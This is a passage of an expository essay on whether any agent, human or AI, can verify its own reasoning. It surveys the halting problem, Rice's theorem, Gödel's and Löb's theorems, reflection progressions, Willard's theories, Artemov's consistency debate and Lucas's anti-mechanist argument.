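# Does Every Intelligence Face the Same Limits When It Tries to Verify Itself?

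## The claim that no intelligence can fully verify itself

Self-verification is a reasoner's attempt to establish that its own reasoning is correct. A mathematician does this when she rereads her own proof, and a proof-checking program does it when run on a proof of its own correctness. An AI system would need to do it to decide whether to replace itself with an improved version. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some forms of self-verification are impossible. Several recent writers draw a much wider conclusion, here called the claim of equal limits: no agent of any kind can fully verify its own reasoning, and making the agent smarter only moves the unverified part somewhere else. Critics reply that the theorems behind this claim rule out complete and universal verification, but that partial verification, which is all anyone achieves in practice, varies greatly between agents.

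Verification here means establishing, by proof or by test, that a system or a piece of reasoning has a stated property. The verifier is whatever does the checking, whether a person, a program, a group or an institution. A verifier is sound if it never approves anything that lacks the property, and complete if it approves everything that has it. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Achieving both is harder. Logicians use the same words for theories, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A sound theory proves only truths, and a complete theory proves or refutes every sentence of its language.

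### Where the claim comes from

Raye makes the most sweeping version of this claim in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an online essay. He counts as intelligent any agent that can encode, retrieve and manipulate information to make decisions, and he holds that the limits apply to evolved and engineered agents alike. Many of them, such as the speed of light, lost historical data and the problem of induction, have little to do with self-verification. But he also argues that no agent, however intelligent, can verify its own soundness, fully audit why it reached its conclusions, or rule out that it is systematically wrong in a way it cannot detect. He writes that superintelligence "just moves your blind spot".

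Raye also argues that a superintelligence cannot escape the problem by modifying itself, because it cannot fully verify that its successor keeps what mattered about the original. Nor can superintelligences solve it by checking one another, Raye argues, because a collective is still an object in the world it reasons about. This may show that a collective has no complete outside view of itself, but it doesn't rule out that two members with different blind spots catch more errors than one. The essay relies on famous theorems without proving anything from them, and it sometimes infers too much. For example, Raye infers from Rice's theorem that an intelligence can learn what another will do only by simulating it. But simulation doesn't settle the matter in general either. If an arbitrary program is still running after a year, the observer still doesn't know whether it will ever stop.

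A decade earlier, Yampolskiy (2016) proposed studying verifiers as mathematical objects in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. His types include the single human mathematician, the mathematical community, the mechanical proof checker, human-machine hybrids, superintelligent verifiers, and oracles, which are hypothetical devices exempt from the usual limits of computation. His main argument is the regress of verifiers. Trust in a proof can be no stronger than trust in its verifier, so each verifier needs another to check it, and eventually there are none left. The last verifier is typically one human being, whose internal workings nobody can verify with present technology and perhaps nobody ever could. A verifier that certified itself would stop the regress, but it might certify itself because of an error it contains.

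Yampolskiy then argues that because an AI system can serve as a verifier, and nobody can verify a verifier with certainty, nobody can verify an AI system with certainty. Using more resources still increases confidence, and he expects probabilistic methods to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He applies the same limit to his own argument, conceding in his acknowledgements that it is subject to unverifiability and only probably correct.

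Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, uses mathematics to reach a related conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?* Most of the paper concerns the rules that block unacceptable requests to a chatbot, but its last theorems are general. If every decision an AI system makes is a computation, then for any proof checker there is a truth that the checker cannot verify by any proof.

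The argument follows a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the string *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so for any given *n* the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. A program can search through all strings and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of such a statement for a given *n*, and then print the string. This program consists of some fixed code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down, so for large *n* the program is shorter than *n* bits. If it ever printed a string, the statement just proved about that string would be false. For large *n*, a sound checker therefore never accepts a proof of any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

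Vassilev concludes that AI systems, including superintelligent ones, will always have limits "in ways similar to humans". The theorem applies only to AI systems, and he assumes that humans have similar limits. He published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument, but between them they supply the following premises.

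1. *Computation*: every agent that reasons, whether it evolved or somebody built it, reasons by a procedure that a computer program could carry out.
2. *Theorem*: no such procedure can decide correctly, for every piece of reasoning, its own included, whether that reasoning has a property such as correctness.
3. *Regress*: a verdict deserves no more trust than the verifier that gave it, so every verifier either needs a further verifier or has to vouch for itself.
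4. *Augmentation*: an agent that improves itself is still an agent of the same kind, so Computation, Theorem and Regress hold of the improved agent too.
5. *Collectives*: a group of agents, up to a whole civilisation, counts as one more agent of that kind.

*Conclusion*: every agent leaves some of its own reasoning unverified, and augmentation only moves the unverified part. All agents therefore face the same limits.

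Theorem and Regress are independent premises, so a defence against one is not a defence against the other. They are easy to confuse, and Yampolskiy sometimes confuses them. If every question about programs had an algorithmic answer, Regress would still apply, because someone could make a mistake when writing the algorithm down, or the hardware could fail. Theorem would still apply even if every verifier ran flawlessly, because a flawless verifier would still have to abstain on some questions.

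Other recent work addresses individual premises. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses Löb's theorem, which limits how far a theory can prove its own soundness, to support Augmentation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources cannot certify from within that it, or its successor, is generally intelligent. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes Theorem, arguing that formal systems face no intrinsic barrier to verifying their own derivations, contrary to the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem.

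The last sentence of the conclusion needs watching. Everyone dies, and it doesn't follow that everyone lives equally long.

### What the theorems rule out

The halting problem is the task of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

If a program H could always correctly output "halts" or "runs forever" for any program and any input, we could use it to build a second program, D. D takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P halts on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

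In the early 1950s, Henry Rice extended the result to what programs do in general. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on their behaviour. "Stops on every input" is semantic, while "contains a while loop" is not, because it depends on the program's text. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program. To prove this, suppose that a program which never produces anything lacks the property (if it has the property, apply the argument to the opposite one). To find out whether P halts on an input, write a new program that first runs P on that input and then, if P finishes, behaves like some program that has the property. If P never finishes, the new program never produces anything, so it lacks the property. The new program therefore has the property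 exactly when P halts, and a procedure that decided the property would also decide halting, which Turing showed no procedure can do.

Turing and Rice showed that every procedure fails on some program, but not that every procedure fails on the same program. Some programs pose no difficulty, such as one that prints a greeting and stops, or one whose loops all run a fixed number of times. Engineers can also refuse programs they cannot verify and write ones they can. So the premise Theorem is true of verifiers that must handle every case, but an agent that wants to verify itself has only one case to handle.

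That one case could be among the hard ones, and self-reference is a good way to produce them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, construct an example for a verifier that may abstain. In the simplest version, a verifier A always finishes, and either reports whether a given program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input, or outputs "don't know". A program G calls A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. If A is sound, it cannot output "well-behaved", because G would then loop. So A outputs something else, and G stops. G is therefore well-behaved, but A cannot certify it.

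Anyone else who trusts A can follow this proof in a minute, but A cannot use it. If A assumed its own soundness, derived that G stops, and then output "well-behaved", G would loop, which would make A unsound.

This is the best support for Augmentation. A designer can extend A to a verifier A′ that handles G, but A′ then fails in the same way on a new program built around A′. As Panigrahy and Sharan write, the strategy "only pushes the problem one step further". A time limit doesn't remove the problem either. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but a sound verifier must abstain on that program unless the verifier itself runs for nearly T steps. Yet the same construction is evidence against a common blind spot, because a different verifier can certify what A cannot, provided that this verifier is right to trust A. Both authors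 also stress that the results concern the worst case, so a system that fails on G may still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to close the gap that the quantifiers leave open. He grants that exhaustive search can, in principle, verify any single fixed finite system, though the search may be hopelessly impractical. Chess, for example, is finite and therefore decidable, but it has around 10⁴⁴ positions. He argues that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast across all cases, even finite ones. But he puts more weight on systems that keep rewriting themselves, where a certificate for one version may not apply to the next.

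He then turns the regress of verifiers into a theorem about a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below. A supervisor less expressive than the system it checks cannot see all of that system's behaviour. To check everything, it must be at least as expressive, and then it needs a supervisor of its own, so no finite tower provides an unconditional guarantee. This single-author preprint gives the most exact statement of the regress so far, but the theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself in ways that can destroy the property being verified. Expressive power does not require self-modification. A designer can freeze the supervisor's code, and on a finite machine the frozen supervisor is a fixed finite system, the kind that Gumbau Mezquita admits can be verified, with trade-offs.

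### What "equal" could mean

Suppose that all five premises hold. Whether the limits are then equal depends on what one means by the word.

"The same limits" might mean that a single impossibility theorem applies to every agent. Raye and Vassilev argue mostly for this, and if Computation is true they are right, since neither Turing's proof nor Rice's depends on the verifier's speed or size. But this is a weak sort of equality, because the same theorem would apply to a first-year student and the entire mathematical profession, and it would still matter which of them checked a proof.

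One might also mean *the same remainder*, that is, that every agent has the same amount of error left after checking as much as it can, or that removing the error takes every agent the same effort. This thesis is much stronger, and the sources contain very little support for it. Yampolskiy does quote Philip Davis's 1972 remark that the probabilities of error for man and machine are roughly of the same order of magnitude. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, he reports that mechanical checkers are believed to be more accurate than mathematicians and can get through proofs too long for any person to survey, such as a 200-terabyte computer proof, though they are worse at seeing the big picture. Raye allows that a superintelligence would easily avoid fatigue, motivated reasoning and the narrowness of human working memory. The practical advice NIST draws from Vassilev's theorem is to keep finding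 and repairing weaknesses until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have, which also presupposes that the remainder varies with effort.

A third meaning is *the same remedies*, that every agent can deal with its remaining error in the same ways. This appears to be false. An engineer can copy a program, read its source code and run it a thousand times from an identical starting state, which nobody can do with a mathematician. But a second copy of a program repeats the mistakes of the first, while a mathematician can show her proof to colleagues who trained elsewhere and make different mistakes. How much these differences matter is harder to judge and depends on the agent.

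We can test the claim on eight cases: a formal theory, a human mathematician, an evolved mind, a proof checker, an agent that modifies itself, a language model, a weak checker facing strong provers, and a civilisation that augments itself. Each case needs separate answers about the theorem, the remainder and the remedies.

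## A formal theory that tries to prove its own consistency

A formal theory is the simplest of the eight cases because it has no fatigue or hardware failures, and anyone can read its axioms and rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include an induction axiom for every property that PA's language can express: if 0 has the property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it.

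A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. This is a modest requirement, since a consistent theory may still prove falsehoods. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language, because anything follows from a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

PA's sentences are about numbers rather than proofs, so Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. "The number *p* codes a proof of the sentence A" then becomes a relation between numbers that a program can check and PA can express. For a theory T, let □A stand for the sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T", or "A is provable" for short. Logicians usually express the consistency of T as the sentence "0 = 1 is not provable", abbreviated Con(T).

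### Gödel's second theorem and what it assumes

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that T does not prove Con(T), provided that T meets four conditions.

1. T is consistent.
2. T is computably axiomatised, meaning that a program can list its axioms.
3. T contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own formulas and proofs. A small part of PA, with very restricted induction and the assumption that powers of 2 always exist, is normally enough.
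4. The formula □ expresses provability in T in a standard way.

The fourth condition needs spelling out. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, uses the customary three derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

By D1, if T proves a sentence A, then T also proves that A is provable in T. By D2, T proves that if A and "if A then B" are both provable in T, then so is B. D3 is D1 formalized within T, which means T proves that if A is provable in T, then "A is provable in T" is also provable in T.

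All four conditions are needed. An inconsistent theory proves its own consistency along with everything else. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is a consistent theory with no gaps, but no program can list axioms for it, so nobody could use it to check anything. The fourth condition matters because of a trick Barkley Rosser invented in the 1930s. Suppose a proof of A counts only if no proof with a smaller code proves the negation of A. Many theories can prove that they are consistent in this sense. But Heck (2019) points out in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that a very weak arithmetic proves the same thing about many inconsistent theories. It can do this for any inconsistent theory whose first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

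### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem is a special case of a result that Martin Löb published in 1955. Gödel's sentence asserts its own unprovability, and Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb answered by showing that T proves "if A is provable, then A" only when T already proves A.

To derive this, suppose that T proves □A → A. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T.

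1. □A → A. This is the supposition.
2. L ↔ (□L → A). Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies a sentence L of this kind, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A".
3. □(L → (□L → A)). Apply D1 to one half of line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → A). Apply D2 to line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □A). Apply D2 again, inside line 4.
6. □L → □□L. This is D3.
7. □L → □A. Combine lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → A. Combine lines 7 and 1.
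9. L. By line 2, L is equivalent to line 8.
10. □L. Apply D1 to line 9.
11. A. Combine lines 8 and 10.

The derivation uses arithmetic only for D1, D2, D3 and the sentence L, so *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) also applies it to formal models of belief. Whether the derivation tells us anything about people is a separate dispute.

Now let A be the false sentence 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so T proves that "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So T cannot prove Con(T) if it is consistent, which is Gödel's second theorem.

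Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) remark in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that it is Gödel's theorem applied to another theory. If T doesn't prove A, then T plus the negation of A is consistent, so this larger theory cannot prove its own consistency. Its consistency is equivalent to the unprovability of A in T. So T cannot prove that if A is false then A is unprovable, which is equivalent to □A → A.

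Sentences of the form □A → A are called reflection principles. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, takes the collection of them, one for each A, as a statement of T's soundness. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove □A → A only when it can already prove A, in which case the reflection principle is of no use.

Yet for any particular number *n*, T proves "if *n* codes a proof of A, then A". If *n* does code such a proof, T proves A, and if it doesn't, T can check that it doesn't. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing this first. But T cannot prove the same thing about an unspecified proof, so it can verify every proof it is given and still be unable to prove that its proofs are reliable in general.

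### What a theory's own testimony would be worth

Even if Gödel had been wrong and PA did prove Con(PA), the proof would be weak evidence that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove Con(PA) too. By Gödel's theorem, any theory that meets the last three conditions and proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so an auditor who found such a proof should reject the theory.

A theory's proof of its own inconsistency is also unreliable. If PA is consistent, then so is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), because PA does not prove Con(PA). This second theory proves that PA is inconsistent and, since it contains PA, that it is itself inconsistent. Both conclusions are false if PA is consistent.

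David Hilbert, whose programme Gödel's theorem upset, wanted to prove the consistency of strong theories using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, rather than the full theories themselves. Hardly anyone doubted such reasoning, so a proof of this kind would have been real evidence, because the part used for checking was more trustworthy than the whole. Gödel's theorem rules out this plan as well, at least where a theory such as PA already contains the elementary reasoning. PA proves everything that any part of it proves, so if PA cannot prove its own consistency, no part of it can either, however trustworthy that part is.

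### Adding the missing sentence

The obvious way to augment PA is to add the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Call PA T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus Con(T₀), T₂ be T₁ plus Con(T₁), and so on. If PA proves only truths, so does every theory in this sequence. Gödel's theorem applies to each, so, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes, each is strictly stronger than the one before. The premise Augmentation is exactly right here. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency.

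Turing (1939) asked what happens if one keeps adding consistency statements. Let T_ω contain everything that any of the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on proves. A program can still list its axioms, so T_ω doesn't prove its own consistency either, and one can add Con(T_ω) to get the next theory, T_ω+1. The subscripts are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The finite numbers come first, then ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and much later ω + ω, ω² and beyond.

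Turing then proved that for every true sentence of a certain form, there is a theory at stage ω + 1 that proves it. These sentences say that every number has some property P, where a program can check whether a given number has P. Con(T) has this form, and so does Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The result makes it seem possible to escape incompleteness for these sentences by asserting consistency repeatedly, up to stage ω + 1.

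The catch is that writing down Con(T_ω) requires describing the axioms of T_ω inside arithmetic with a program that lists them, and many programs list the same axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a simplified version of the trick. It uses a rule that lists every axiom of PA and, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, also lists 0 = 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this rule lists exactly the axioms of PA. Adding to PA the statement that the theory listed by this rule is consistent gives a theory that proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines, because a counterexample would have put 0 = 1 among the axioms.

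Nobody learns anything about prime numbers this way. To know that the added sentence asserts only the consistency of PA, one must know that the rule lists only the axioms of PA, which requires already knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Turing built the same trick into a name for ω. His program outputs names for 0, 1, 2 and so on for as long as it finds no counterexample to the sentence he wants to prove. If it finds one, it outputs a name for the successor of the ordinal it is supposed to be naming. The theory at that supposed ordinal would then prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. Asserting that the theory is consistent is therefore a way of asserting that there is no counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements added along the way. *Truth and Turing* calls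 the apparent gain in mathematical knowledge "illusory".

In 1962, Solomon Feferman added reflection principles instead of consistency statements. *Local* reflection adds "if A is provable, then A" for each sentence A. *Uniform* reflection adds "for every *x*, if A(*x*) is provable, then A(*x*)" for each formula A(*x*). Turing had hoped that local reflection would also yield every truth of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that...", but Feferman showed that it doesn't. He also showed that uniform reflection yields every truth of arithmetic at some stage below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

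Pakhomov and colleagues have since found how long the ordering must be. For a true sentence that begins with "for every" and has 2*n* + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers ("for every", "there is", "for every"), an ordering of length ω*ⁿ* + 1 is enough. They also show that ω*ⁿ* is too short for some true sentences with 2*n* blocks. They regard Feferman's bound as a negative result. A suitably rigged name makes any truth provable that early, so the stage at which a sentence becomes provable does not indicate how strong it is unless one uses only natural names.

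To follow the progression while avoiding the rigged names, an agent would have to decide which programs really name ordinals, and no algorithm can do that. The set of correct names, which Stephen Kleene defined, is much further from being computable than the halting problem. There are also single paths through the names along which uniform reflection eventually proves every truth of arithmetic. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), such a path is too complex to define by the usual means, even with the addition of one "there is a set of numbers".

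An agent that strengthens its theory thus gains something at every legitimate step, since T₁ proves things that T₀ cannot. Deciding which further steps are legitimate gets harder as the steps go on, and the theories themselves don't provide the answer.

### Weaker arithmetic and borrowed assumptions

If T₀ cannot prove its own consistency, one might try giving it less arithmetic instead of more. The computer scientist Dan Willard did this in a 2001 paper and many later ones. His theories include an axiom that in effect reads "there is no proof of a contradiction from these axioms, including this one". Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Willard's theories remain consistent because they give up part of ordinary arithmetic.

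These theories omit the assumption that any two numbers have a product. They can express that *x* times *y* equals *z*, and check this for particular numbers, but *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) explains that they treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers rather than as an operation that always gives a result. Roughly, this matters because Gödel's argument depends on numbers large enough to code proofs about proofs. A theory with multiplication can quickly establish that such numbers exist, because squaring a number doubles the number of binary digits, while doubling it adds only one.

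These theories are heavily restricted, and the restrictions are hard to loosen. Willard's best-known examples also use only semantic tableaux, a method of proof in which one cannot prove a lemma and then use it freely. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he reports that two of these theories become inconsistent if one restores the assumption that products always exist. The 2020 paper adds that they also become inconsistent if every sentence of the form "A or not A" is made an axiom, even though the theories already prove each of these sentences.

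Willard's theories show that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to every conceivable reasoner, since its third condition can fail. But they are a poor model of successful self-verification, because each one includes the statement "I am consistent" as an assumption. If we believe that statement, it is because Willard proved it from outside the theory, with ordinary mathematics.

Gerhard Gentzen took the opposite course in 1936 and proved the consistency of PA using an assumption that PA does not contain. He assigned every derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Then he described a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. If PA contained a contradiction, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

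The argument needs much less arithmetic than PA has, apart from the claim that no such sequence exists below ε₀. As Gadsby recalls, Gentzen also showed that PA proves the corresponding induction principle for every ordinal below ε₀. PA cannot prove the principle for ε₀ itself, because it could then carry out Gentzen's argument and prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Gentzen's proof uses a long induction along ordinals, but only for properties that a program can check. PA uses shorter inductions on properties of any complexity, including ones that no program could check. Neither set of assumptions contains the other. The proof is therefore progress for someone who doubts induction on complicated properties but trusts induction along ordinals, and not for someone with the opposite doubts. Either way, the assurance comes from outside PA and is not circular.

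### Consistency up to a given length

Nobody will ever use a proof with more symbols than there are atoms in the galaxy, so one could settle for a proof in PA that PA has no contradiction of length up to *n*. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this. There are only finitely many proofs of a given length, and a proof in PA can check them all. But the number of proofs to check grows exponentially with *n*, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

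Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that much shorter proofs exist. In PA, standard set theory and many other theories, the statement for *n* has a proof whose length is bounded by a polynomial in *n*. The theory first defines truth for sentences of limited length, which it can do even though it cannot define truth for all its sentences at once. It then proves that every line of a short proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, no short proof ends with it.

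Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pudlák independently proved a lower bound on the proof's length, which must be at least *n*^ε for some ε above zero that depends on the theory. Writing down the number *n* takes only about log *n* symbols, so a statement that fits on a single line can have a shortest PA proof too long to fit in the observable universe. Panigrahy and Sharan's result about time limits has the same form.

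Adding Con(PA) as an axiom, which gives T₁, shortens the proof that PA has no contradiction of length up to *n* from a power of *n* to about log *n*. The axiom rules out contradictions of every length, so T₁ only has to apply it to *n*, and the proof is little longer than the numeral for *n*. The old lower bound still applies to T₁'s proofs that T₁ itself has no contradiction of length up to *n*.

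Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that it has no contradiction of length up to *n*, but the regress of verifiers remains. That proof is itself in PA, and if it is longer than *n* symbols, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Löb's theorem also has a bounded version. For any fixed length *k* and sentence A, T can prove "if A has a proof of length at most *k*, then A" by checking every proof up to that length. Either one of them proves A, or none does. This useful reflection principle holds even when T doesn't prove A, so one might hope that Löb's theorem doesn't limit an agent with finite resources.

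Andrew Critch showed in 2019 why this hope fails if we want a single argument that covers all lengths. Take a sentence A(*k*) for each number *k*, and a limit on proof length that grows with *k*. The limit has to grow somewhat faster than log *k*, because a proof about *k* must at least have room to write *k* down. Suppose that T proves, for all large *k* at once, "if A(*k*) has a proof within the limit for *k*, then A(*k*)". Then T proves A(*k*) for all large *k*. If every A(*k*) is the sentence 0 = 1, the supposition amounts to a proof of Con(T), and the result reduces to Gödel's theorem. T can still prove that its short proofs are reliable one length at a time, but the work grows with the length.

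### Consistency as a scheme

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks logicians have misread Gödel's theorem for nearly a century. He first argued this in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), and his later *Provability of Consistency* sets out the argument in full. He accepts Gödel's mathematics but denies that Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency.

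Artemov's reason concerns the word "every" in Con(PA), the sentence stating that every number fails to code a proof of a contradiction. But the axioms of PA also hold in structures with "nonstandard" elements larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because a nonstandard element meets the arithmetical condition for coding a proof of 0 = 1. It codes no actual proof, since actual proofs are finite. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is too strong, and that we should instead express consistency as an infinite scheme of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

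PA proves each of these sentences easily, because each requires checking only one number. Artemov also asks for a *selector proof* of the scheme, which consists of a program that produces a proof of the *n*th sentence when given *n*, and a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds. The theory T_ω from Turing's sequence is the simplest example. Any derivation in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some T*ₙ*. T_ω has Con(T*ₙ*) as an axiom, so the derivation does not end in a contradiction.

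PA has no such axioms, but it proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. Grobner uses this to extend Artemov's result to standard set theory and other theories. Given a derivation, his program picks out the axioms it uses, takes a proof that those axioms are consistent, and infers that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. He adds that Pudlák's work on finite lengths already contains much of the technical substance. *Provability of Consistency* disputes the premise Theorem because it concludes that Gödel's theorem forbids only "compact" proofs, in which one finite set of axioms serves for every *n*.

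Selector proofs are too easy to get. Weaver had given the essential argument years earlier. If a given number doesn't code a contradiction, PA proves the sentence saying so. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that sentence. So PA proves the sentence in either case, and this reasoning can be carried out within PA. Heck pointed out that a fragment of PA proves the same thing about every theory with a little arithmetic, even PA plus 0 = 1, which is plainly inconsistent. A selector proof therefore gives little assurance that a theory is consistent.

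Artemov replied the next day that Heck had misunderstood him and that his paper had already rejected the weak notion Heck was attacking. His actual proposal requires a genuine mathematical argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction. The formal selector proof then shows only that this argument uses no assumptions beyond PA. Heck answered that the argument in Artemov's paper was just an informal proof of the weak notion. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov makes this requirement explicit and fairly points out that his critics also rely on informal judgement, since they have no other way to tell that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version doesn't.

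But any reassurance for a doubter then comes from the informal argument, which is available only to someone who already accepts the axioms of PA. Gadsby, who takes no side in the dispute, discusses a theorem that illustrates this. A theory T has a selector proof that another theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is true but not reassuring. The theorem also shows that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of T₁, so the method doesn't reach even one step up Turing's ladder.

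It also isn't clear that nonstandard elements are to blame. If the variables range over the ordinary numbers, as they do when people use PA to talk about arithmetic, Con(PA) means exactly that PA has no proof of a contradiction. Goldbach's conjecture is about "every" even number in the same sense, and nobody proposes to replace it with an infinite scheme.

Artemov's result is genuine, but it concerns derivations that someone already has. For each of them, PA can prove that it does not end in 0 = 1, but anyone who has the derivation can check this by reading its last line. Knowing that no derivation will ever end that way requires inferring "no *n* codes a contradiction" from "for every *n*, PA proves that *n* does not code a contradiction", and Weaver shows that this inference is not always available in a consistent theory containing PA. Someone who trusts PA can make the inference herself,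 but then she did not need PA's proofs in the first place.

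## A human mathematician and Gödel's theorem

PA cannot prove that PA is consistent, yet most mathematicians believe it is, and many would say they know it. Some philosophers and scientists have concluded that a human mathematician can do something no machine can. If they are right, the premise Computation is false of people, and the human mind escapes at least one limit that applies to every program. Alternatively, Gödel's theorem might apply to people just as it does to PA, or people might fail to meet its conditions, as an inconsistent theory does.

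### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel took up the question in a 1951 lecture. He imagined an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and paper and never makes a mistake. Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences she can prove. Every sentence in K is true, because she makes no mistakes.

Gödel claimed that either no formal theory proves exactly the sentences in K, or K leaves out some arithmetical truths, which no human being could ever prove or refute. He added that both might be true. In his words, either the mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems", which are problems about whole-number solutions to equations.

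*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) sets out the proof step by step. Suppose some formal theory F proves exactly the sentences in K. Then F proves only truths, so it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, F does not prove Con(F), although Con(F) is true. F does not prove the negation either, because the negation is false. Since K contains exactly the sentences F proves, the ideal mathematician can neither prove nor refute Con(F).

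Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that it can reach every mathematical truth. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that he thought the mind's special power was its ability to find new axioms, but that he admitted he had no convincing argument for either belief. He also thought that each half of the disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he reasoned, it cannot be just a brain with finitely many neurons. If some truths are beyond us, then mathematics is not our own creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. The second inference is weak, because people create computer programs and often don't know whether they will ever stop.

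Gödel also described what would follow if the mind were a machine. We could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the machine proves is true. The mind would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and we would mistake this inability for inexhaustible power. This comes close to the claim that every intelligence faces the same limits, but Gödel presented it only as a possibility.

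### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove the first half of the disjunction. His argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) is roughly as follows.

1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many initial assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, which gives a formal theory F. Its theorems are the sentences that the machine can produce as true.
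2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G(F), amounting to "F does not prove this sentence", that F does not prove.
3. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
4. So we can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. His opponent, the mechanist, specifies a machine that is supposed to model the mind, and Lucas replies with the machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist can build a better machine, but it will have a Gödel sentence of its own. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who defeats one machine in this way has not defeated all machines at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't need to, since a model of the mind has to be one particular machine. He also argues that adding a device that produces Gödel sentences one after another doesn't help the mechanist,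 because the machine with the device is a new machine, and the mind can reply with that machine's Gödel sentence.

The first problem is in step 3. Ernest Nagel and James Newman had given an earlier version of the argument, and in 1960 Hilary Putnam objected that a person can establish only the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". F can prove this too, so the person has no advantage over the machine until she shows that F is consistent.

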